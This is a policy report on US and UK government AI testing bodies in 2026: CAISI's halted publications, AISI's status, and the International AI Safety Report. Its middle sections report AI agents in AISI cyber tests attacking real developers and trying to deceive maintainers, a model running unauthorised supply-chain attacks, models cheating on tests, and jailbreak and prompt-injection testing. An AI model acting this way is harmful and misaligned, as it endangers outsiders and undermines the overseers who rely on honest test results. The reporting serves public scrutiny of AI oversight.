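The Kimi K3 assessment is weaker evidence because it was produced quickly and may omit censorship simply for lack of time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the model's release, before anyone could download it, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the assessment to a selection of cyber tests. It reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models.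 Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Some of the centre's work has also reached the public through partners. In October Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them, and the best answered roughly two-thirds correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and still answered it. CAISI could publish this kind of risk finding itself, but here a private company controlled the announcement.

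### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the public gets when the centre does publish. Z.ai had released the model's weights on 16 June, so CAISI could download them without asking the company for access. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's test results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The testers then compared GLM-5.2 with American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

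| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
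| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. An extra 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. In cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it roughly four months behind. The AI Security Institute got a similar result with its own tests, which gives the estimate some support.

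Z.ai had claimed that the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that the centre wrote itself. GLM-5.2 comes much closer to the American models on the public tests of software repair and science. One possible reason is that public questions leak into training data. But GLM-5.2 trails far behind on the two hacking tests, which are also public, so the difference may lie in the skills tested. Nearly every leading model now does well on the science questions. A buyer with only the developer's figures could not have seen the gap on PortBench.

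The safety results were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. But it never refused when they had it develop attacks step by step without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents all failed when the testers used known methods. CAISI warned that these tests cover only misuse through typed requests, not misuse of a downloaded copy with its safeguards removed.

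The report is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) released it nine days later. It gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it on the day of release. Officials may have spent those nine days clearing it for release, or CAISI may just have been preparing the web page.

### Four explanations for the halt

Secrecy would be the most respectable reason for the halt, but officials probably did not object to all public discussion of cyber capabilities. By the spring of 2026 some models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to worry banks and governments, and the order classified the government's new cyber tests. Detailed reports could show attackers which models to use and for what. Yet CAISI published this kind of information five weeks after the reported halt. The GLM-5.2 report gives attack scores for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release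 for fear of misuse, with some of its protections switched off. Officials may have wanted to withhold only more detailed findings about American models, but the record does not show whether they did.

Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for the missing censorship results. Knowing that a Chinese model avoids certain political subjects does not help anyone break into a network, and the administration's own Action Plan had asked for this work.

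Rivalry between agencies explains more about the halt. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Official documents support part of this. The order puts security agencies in charge, and a national security memorandum from the same week mentions security officials but not CAISI in a section on AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and left CAISI off the list of participants.

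Even so, these documents show who gained authority, not that anyone stopped the reports in order to gain it. A later account also makes the contest look less hostile. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information that around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If that is true, Cairncross already had a say in the centre's affairs, at the commerce secretary's request, two months before the halt. However, the official had an interest in presenting the White House's role as Lutnick's idea.

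Many people were involved in AI security, whatever their formal role, which made it easy to overrule a small technical unit inside a standards agency. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* records that in April Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI companies about the security of their models. The order and the memorandum later gave Vance's office no formal task.

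Hostility to Anthropic explains Burns's departure well, although here too the evidence comes from unnamed officials and from what reporters heard at the time. It does little to explain the halt, which applied to the centre's reports in general. Fall had made his career in government science. The agreements removed from the website were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and their removal did Anthropic no obvious harm.

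Finally, officials may have worried about slowing the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then one of Trump's advisers on AI, had warned that overzealous testing by anyone could delay new models. The reduction from 90 days to 30 suggests that the administration considered such worries when it wrote the order. But ending publication saves companies no time if the tests continue, and by all accounts they did. The halt would help a company only by keeping an embarrassing result from its customers, and the Journal's report offers no evidence that a company asked for this.

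On present evidence, the contest between agencies is the most likely of the four explanations, and the winning side could use secrecy as its argument. None of the four explains the missing censorship tests well. Those may be missing because the centre had little money, no permanent head after July and, according to AP, several departures.

### Objections from Congress and OpenAI

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He was the only signatory of the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published. He agreed with the order's aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had used its public reports to warn American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible",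 to let it publish. He set no deadline and asked no questions.

CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report three weeks later. Budd had defended this kind of work, but there is no evidence that his letter caused the release.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, was more demanding. His letter to Lutnick of 13 August asked for answers to four questions by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the agreements from the website and the block on reports. He also asked how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards, how it would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future ones for propaganda.

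His best argument was that the administration's own Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese censorship, whereas advisers usually get into trouble for contradicting an official plan. The phrase "as appropriate" left officials room to keep a particular result private, and on that reading they owed Congress at most an explanation. AP reported in November that Congress had started asking about the reports, but its story included no answer from the administration.

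In early June, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with leading companies. The Journal reported that company representatives had been making the same case to officials in private.

This support suggests that not all of the industry wanted CAISI quiet, but it also served OpenAI's interests. OpenAI already knew the centre's staff and methods, while the new process might let security officials call a model risky and delay its release. A company can reasonably prefer a familiar civilian tester without caring much whether the public sees the results.

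### Closer to the White House

In October CAISI's place in the government changed again. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. AP, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, reported on 8 November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

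One argument for such a move is that CAISI had little influence where it was. In June the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, restricted Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Advisers who work close to the decision-makers are harder to sideline. People who favour the move told AP that it could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer already advises the prime minister as well.

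Critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to suit the technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP that she wanted nonpartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that such important decisions should be explained in public. AP drew a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles and publishes the data.

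An adviser could have both access to the president and freedom to publish. A written rule could give CAISI's staff direct access to decision-makers and still let the scientists decide what to conclude and publish. But the new arrangement is informal, which is a problem for both sides. An unwritten request gives the scientists no such protection, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone has changed a report.

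### The Super Intelligence Force and the science council's review

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and an executive order of 29 September adopted it. The Hindustan Times lists the force's membership, citing a reported charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. His deputies are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

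The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do. Under its charter, the task force would also examine whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a law would give officials some evidence that companies now provide only voluntarily. Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that the task force would achieve much, and one of them, Lori Trahan, objected that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

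At its first meeting, in the middle of October, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to examine the risks. PCAST is the president's panel of outside science advisers. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, lists three areas for the review:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve good or harmful ends
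- the control of models and who is accountable for them.

These are sensible questions, and the first two overlap with work CAISI already does. The third could lead to advice the administration would not welcome, such as binding duties for developers, but the council's membership makes this less likely. TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe* lists Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairmen, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the members. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that run AI models, and Meta builds its own models.

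Such people know the technology and its costs far better than most officials do, but they also have money at stake in the answer to the third question. Kratsios has a different conflict, because he works for the White House, which sponsors the review. If the October plan went ahead, he also supervises senior CAISI officials. If the centre's tests pointed to a danger that the council played down, he would be responsible for both pieces of advice.

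The White House confirmed to AP that Trump had commissioned the review, but neither AP nor RedState reports a deadline or a promise to publish the results. The council would have to deliver its findings before February for the task force to use them.

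## Britain's AI Security Institute, a tester inside a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has the access to the head of government that some people want for CAISI, and it has kept publishing. AISI's *Blog* lists 18 posts from mid-June to late October 2026, the months after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop. But AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, its American counterpart. It needs ministers' permission to publish, and it relies on companies to provide the models it tests before release.

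### Status, powers and money

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), he did this to put technology policy inside the departments that run the economy and public services. SC Magazine UK reported that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

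No act of Parliament defines AISI's purpose or powers, and AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), a technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and did not offer AISI any such powers.

Ministers can direct the institute's work. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" it to test models from any country, whether or not their weights were public. It is less clear whether a minister could stop the director from publishing a report. AISI normally chooses which results to release, but it has no separate legal right to publish, so a minister presumably could.

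AISI shares much of what it learns only with the companies, which use it to repair their safeguards, or with Britain's security agencies. In one test, a team got an AI system to give instructions for making anthrax. A New York Times reporter watched but agreed not to name the system. The reporter's article, which also appeared in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, puts AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

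Comparisons of AISI's budget with that of America's CAISI differ mainly in how they count the American one. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million, which is between eight and nine times CAISI's $10 million from Congress. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six because it also counts CAISI's loan. The government awarded AISI £240 million in 2025, and The Indian Express puts its total government backing at £360 million, but neither figure is an annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

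### Dropping "safety" from the name

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name less than four months later. AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said his department was handling through other programmes.

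Kyle's defence was that AISI should study the most serious risks, and that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also argued that Britain could not benefit from AI without reducing its risks. He promised in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change".

Critics thought the government was losing interest in safety. Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. The government's plan for growth through AI, published that January, did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

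DSIT's announcement also gave critics a more specific reason for concern, because it included a new agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The department that tested Anthropic's models now also wanted the company's help, which gave it a motive to prefer mild findings, even if it never acted on that motive.

AISI's publications since the name change mostly support Kyle's promise of continuity. They include research on whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter users or disclose that they are machines, and on how they persuade people. AISI has also continued to study models that evade human control. No title on its blog, before or after the change, concerns bias or discrimination. AISI probably gave up a subject it had barely begun, but the government still used the announcement to tell researchers that it did not want such work from its best-funded testers.

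### Findings in the developers' own documents

Companies have disclosed some of AISI's most awkward findings. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested the protections in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with their protections removed, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave British and American testers similar access. They found a way round Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic rebuilt the whole system instead of patching it.

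By mid-2026 such results regularly appeared in system cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This puts outside findings in a document that customers read. But the developer writes the card, so readers cannot tell which findings it left out or toned down unless AISI publishes its own account.

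AISI often publishes what it finds. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability tests. This was awkward for AISI too, because cheating makes its test scores harder to trust.

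Ministers have generally welcomed alarming results. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, they cited the Mythos findings and warned companies that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. AISI published its first report on trends in December 2025, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it showed how seriously Britain took responsible development. Ministers who take credit for a warning have little reason to suppress it, but taking credit does not commit them to acting on it.

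### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, led to a clearer disagreement between AISI and a developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

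AISI looked for one kind of misbehaviour, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. The tests were entirely simulated. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

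Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave better in ordinary office work and still attack more often when an attack would help it finish a difficult task. AISI's figure casts doubt on any general claim that the newer model respects limits better, although it is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use. OpenAI had already qualified its claim on 9 September, adding that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

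AISI had tested Astra before its release, but this finding became public only 25 days after the release, so customers who had already adopted the model got the warning late. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or a minister held it back. AISI called the evaluation new, so it may have needed the time to finish it.

### Agents that acted against real people

In July 2026 AISI's own testing went wrong. The tests involved agents, meaning AI systems that work through a long task by themselves using software tools. AISI gave them hacking problems on simulated networks, and some of them took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* dates this activity to 25–28 July. It covers 122 runs with seven models:

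| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

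The table's misbehaviour rate for Mythos 5, about a fifth of runs, is unreliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not a fictional exercise.

AISI accepted much of the blame. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Nobody monitored the runs live, and AISI conceded it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

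On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Later that day, AISI disabled all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's published account of its model's part in the incident matches this description of the alert and response, but it may draw on what AISI told the company.

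The incident report gives no date for the end of the pause. AISI had tested Astra by 3 September, so some work must have restarted within about five weeks. On 1 October AISI described its new security measures and what it still had to do. It had promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

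The disclosure embarrassed AISI, the ministers responsible for it and two companies whose cooperation it needs. The incident would have been hard to keep secret, since strangers had seen the malicious code and the companies knew. But AISI published far more than it needed to, including its own mistakes. It also said it would ask METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, to review the incident independently.

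### The missing AI bill

When the UK government founded AISI, its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's research would provide tools for regulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers. CyberScoop reports that then prime minister Keir Starmer retreated from the manifesto promise after Donald Trump's election.

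Ministers have since pointed to AISI when members of Parliament ask them to do more. In May 2026, one minister was asked whether the government would amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with the latest models, and began by praising AISI's work with the companies, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Burnham's government at first sounded keener on regulation. According to the law firm TLT (2026), Narayan, now attending cabinet, told the Financial Times that the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate the risks of AI to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. But its AI policy update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. The next day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill to ban developing superintelligence, though they were exploring narrower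 measures on national security.

Two parliamentary committees were pressing the government to do more. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Narayan had told the Joint Committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it.

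AISI's evidence makes purely voluntary arrangements harder to defend. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and by its measurements dangerous capabilities are growing faster. The July incident is weaker evidence for a law on developers, because a government tester had switched off the companies' filters. AISI has not publicly called for a bill, so ministers have not overruled it by failing to introduce one. In October, AISI set out the safety practices it considered most urgent and proposed to develop them with industry.

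Supporters of the voluntary system can also cite how much access AISI has had. A legally compelled company might hand over only the minimum required, whereas OpenAI gave AISI prototypes and models without safeguards. The leading developers are also American. Britain could ban the sale of an untested model, but it would struggle to make a California company hand over one that the US government wanted to keep in the country.

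### A block from Washington

No British minister is known to have blocked an AISI report or overruled one of its findings, though successful suppression would leave little trace. The only recorded block came from the White House and affected access to models, not publication.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was also named in reports of the halt at CAISI. A senior American official said the aim was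 to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, saw this as part of a pattern, as Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model. If the American policy was as constant as the official claimed, it was already in force when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and Astra before its release. The request may therefore delay AISI's tests more often than it prevents them.

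AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but could still test models that represented major advances across the industry. Another committee found AISI less forthcoming. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI had taken almost two months without confirming a request to meet, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The incident in July and the move to a new department may explain the slow reply.

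On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. When asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

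### David Nutt and the rules for dissenting advisers

Britain's rules for scientific advisers who disagree with ministers date from a dispute over drugs. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a committee of outside experts that advises on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In 2009 he argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal category against the council's advice.

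The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt that October. Johnson argued that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Nutt's supporters replied that he had presented scientific evidence, and that an adviser who must stay silent after ministers reject his advice is not independent. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

In March 2010 the government issued its Principles of Scientific Advice to Government. They let independent advisers speak publicly and tell ministers not to interfere politically with the advisers' work. Advisers must respect that ministers decide policy, and should make clear when they are speaking for themselves. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should explain their reasons if they decide against it. The principles have no statutory force, so a minister who ignores them faces mainly political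 consequences.

They cover members of scientific advisory committees and other independent advisers, but not civil servants or other advisers employed by the government. Most of AISI's scientists are therefore not covered, even when their work is independent in practice. An academic on an advisory committee could publicly defend a finding about a dangerous model after a minister rejected it, but the AISI scientist who ran the test would need permission to do so.

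AISI's civil servants come under the Civil Service Code instead. It requires them to give ministers accurate, evidence-based advice and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. It also forbids them to disclose official information without authority. A scientist at AISI who believed a minister had improperly buried a finding could complain within the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, but the code would not allow her to publish the finding herself.

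## International reports on AI risk and the withdrawal of US support

AISI's scientists need permission to publish their findings. AISI also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, but no minister controls that report's wording. The International AI Safety Report reviews, about once a year, what researchers know about the most capable AI systems and their dangers. Thirty governments supported the first edition, in January 2025. The United States withheld its support from the second, in February 2026, and nine days later voted against a new United Nations panel that does similar work.

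### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

As host of the 2023 Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the review agreed there. He published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts. The second had more than 100, about 30 of whom did the writing.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and charities, and to an advisory panel of government nominees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the second edition. The writers decide which comments to accept.

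The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair, Bengio, decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the content, including the final wording. The government nominees meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and a nominee who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report may not recommend policies. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the nominees' contribution as technical feedback only.

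Britain has more influence than the other governments because AISI's staff collate the nominees' comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. A cautious civil servant could soften a sentence at any of these stages, but Bengio can restore the original wording. He wrote in the first edition that the British government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

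Both editions carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them. The State Department put a similar notice on Gladstone's plan. For the international reports, the notice is part of the arrangement, since governments can let scientists write freely if the result does not commit them to anything. As technology secretary, Kyle co-signed a foreword to the first edition, and that foreword declared that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". He removed "safety" from AISI's name sixteen days after the report came out.

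### The missing American nominee

A government supports the report by nominating someone to the advisory panel. The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department for the first edition. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, but the writers had finished it in early December, so the support came from the Biden administration.

The Trump administration did not withdraw US support at once. The list of nominees in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, dated 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, for the United States. Australia and the Philippines had nobody on the panel then. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in *Second Key Update*, one of two short reports issued between the editions, though they may have carried the number over.

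The second edition lists 29 of the original 30 countries, including China but not the United States.

When the second edition appeared, Bengio confirmed that American officials had declined to sign the final version, and said they had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked it to explain, so Bengio is the only source for what happened in private. He was in a position to know, and the list of countries confirms that the Americans left, but neither Bengio nor the list gives the reason.

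The report did not need a US signature to be published, and the rules gave the United States no veto. An American nominee who disliked a passage could have asked for a footnote, an option that a UK government notice updated in July 2025 still offered nominees. By declining to be named, the United States therefore disowned the report without explaining what, if anything, it disagreed with.

The US government's refusal to support the report did not delay it or drive out American scientists, and researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley helped write it. But the refusal left nobody in the US government with the task of promoting the findings, which nominees are expected to do in their own countries. The report did not depend on American support, although Bengio said a wider international consensus was better for understanding AI.

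### Did the findings drive the United States away?

Several findings in the second edition fit poorly with American policy. Bengio and colleagues found that testing models before release had become less reliable because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Risks that tests miss are hard to demonstrate, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

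The writers also found that most measures to manage AI risk were voluntary and that current safeguards remained fallible. These findings were awkward for the department, which had promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The writers also reported experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people as effectively as human writing did. In its AI Action Plan, however, the administration wanted NIST to drop misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

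No public evidence links these findings to the refusal, and other parts of the second edition suited the US government better than the first edition had. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the scope to dangers from the most advanced systems. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as separate subjects, and the first two were among the subjects the administration most disliked. They kept cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were CAISI's priorities. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an AI agent had finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. An administration worried about hacking could have used that result.

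The report did not call for immediate regulation either. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. An official who opposed new rules could have quoted the warning about acting too early.

A general retreat from international bodies explains the refusal better. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. In February it opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI before the panel had written anything, so it cannot have been objecting to the panel's findings. Still, American officials commented on drafts of the safety report, which suggests that some of them cared about its contents. They may have failed to get a change they wanted, or their superiors may have decided not to sign the report regardless of what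 was in it.

### How the UN chose its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules and limits it to non-military AI. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

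The Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States did not demand a vote on it, although that day it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its attitude to the panel thus hardened between the summer of 2025 and the following February, much as its attitude to the safety report did.

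More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. António Guterres, the secretary-general, then proposed a list of 40, and on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on it. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

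Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to AP (2026). She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Her complaint about transparency has some substance, because UN bodies and the secretary-general chose the members, although the call for candidates was public and had published criteria. Her objection about authority is weaker, since the resolution gives the panel no power to regulate or to prescribe policy.

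Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, because of his links to Russian state institutions, including a leading bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. The United States voted against the whole list, including the panel's two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, formerly of the University of Colorado.

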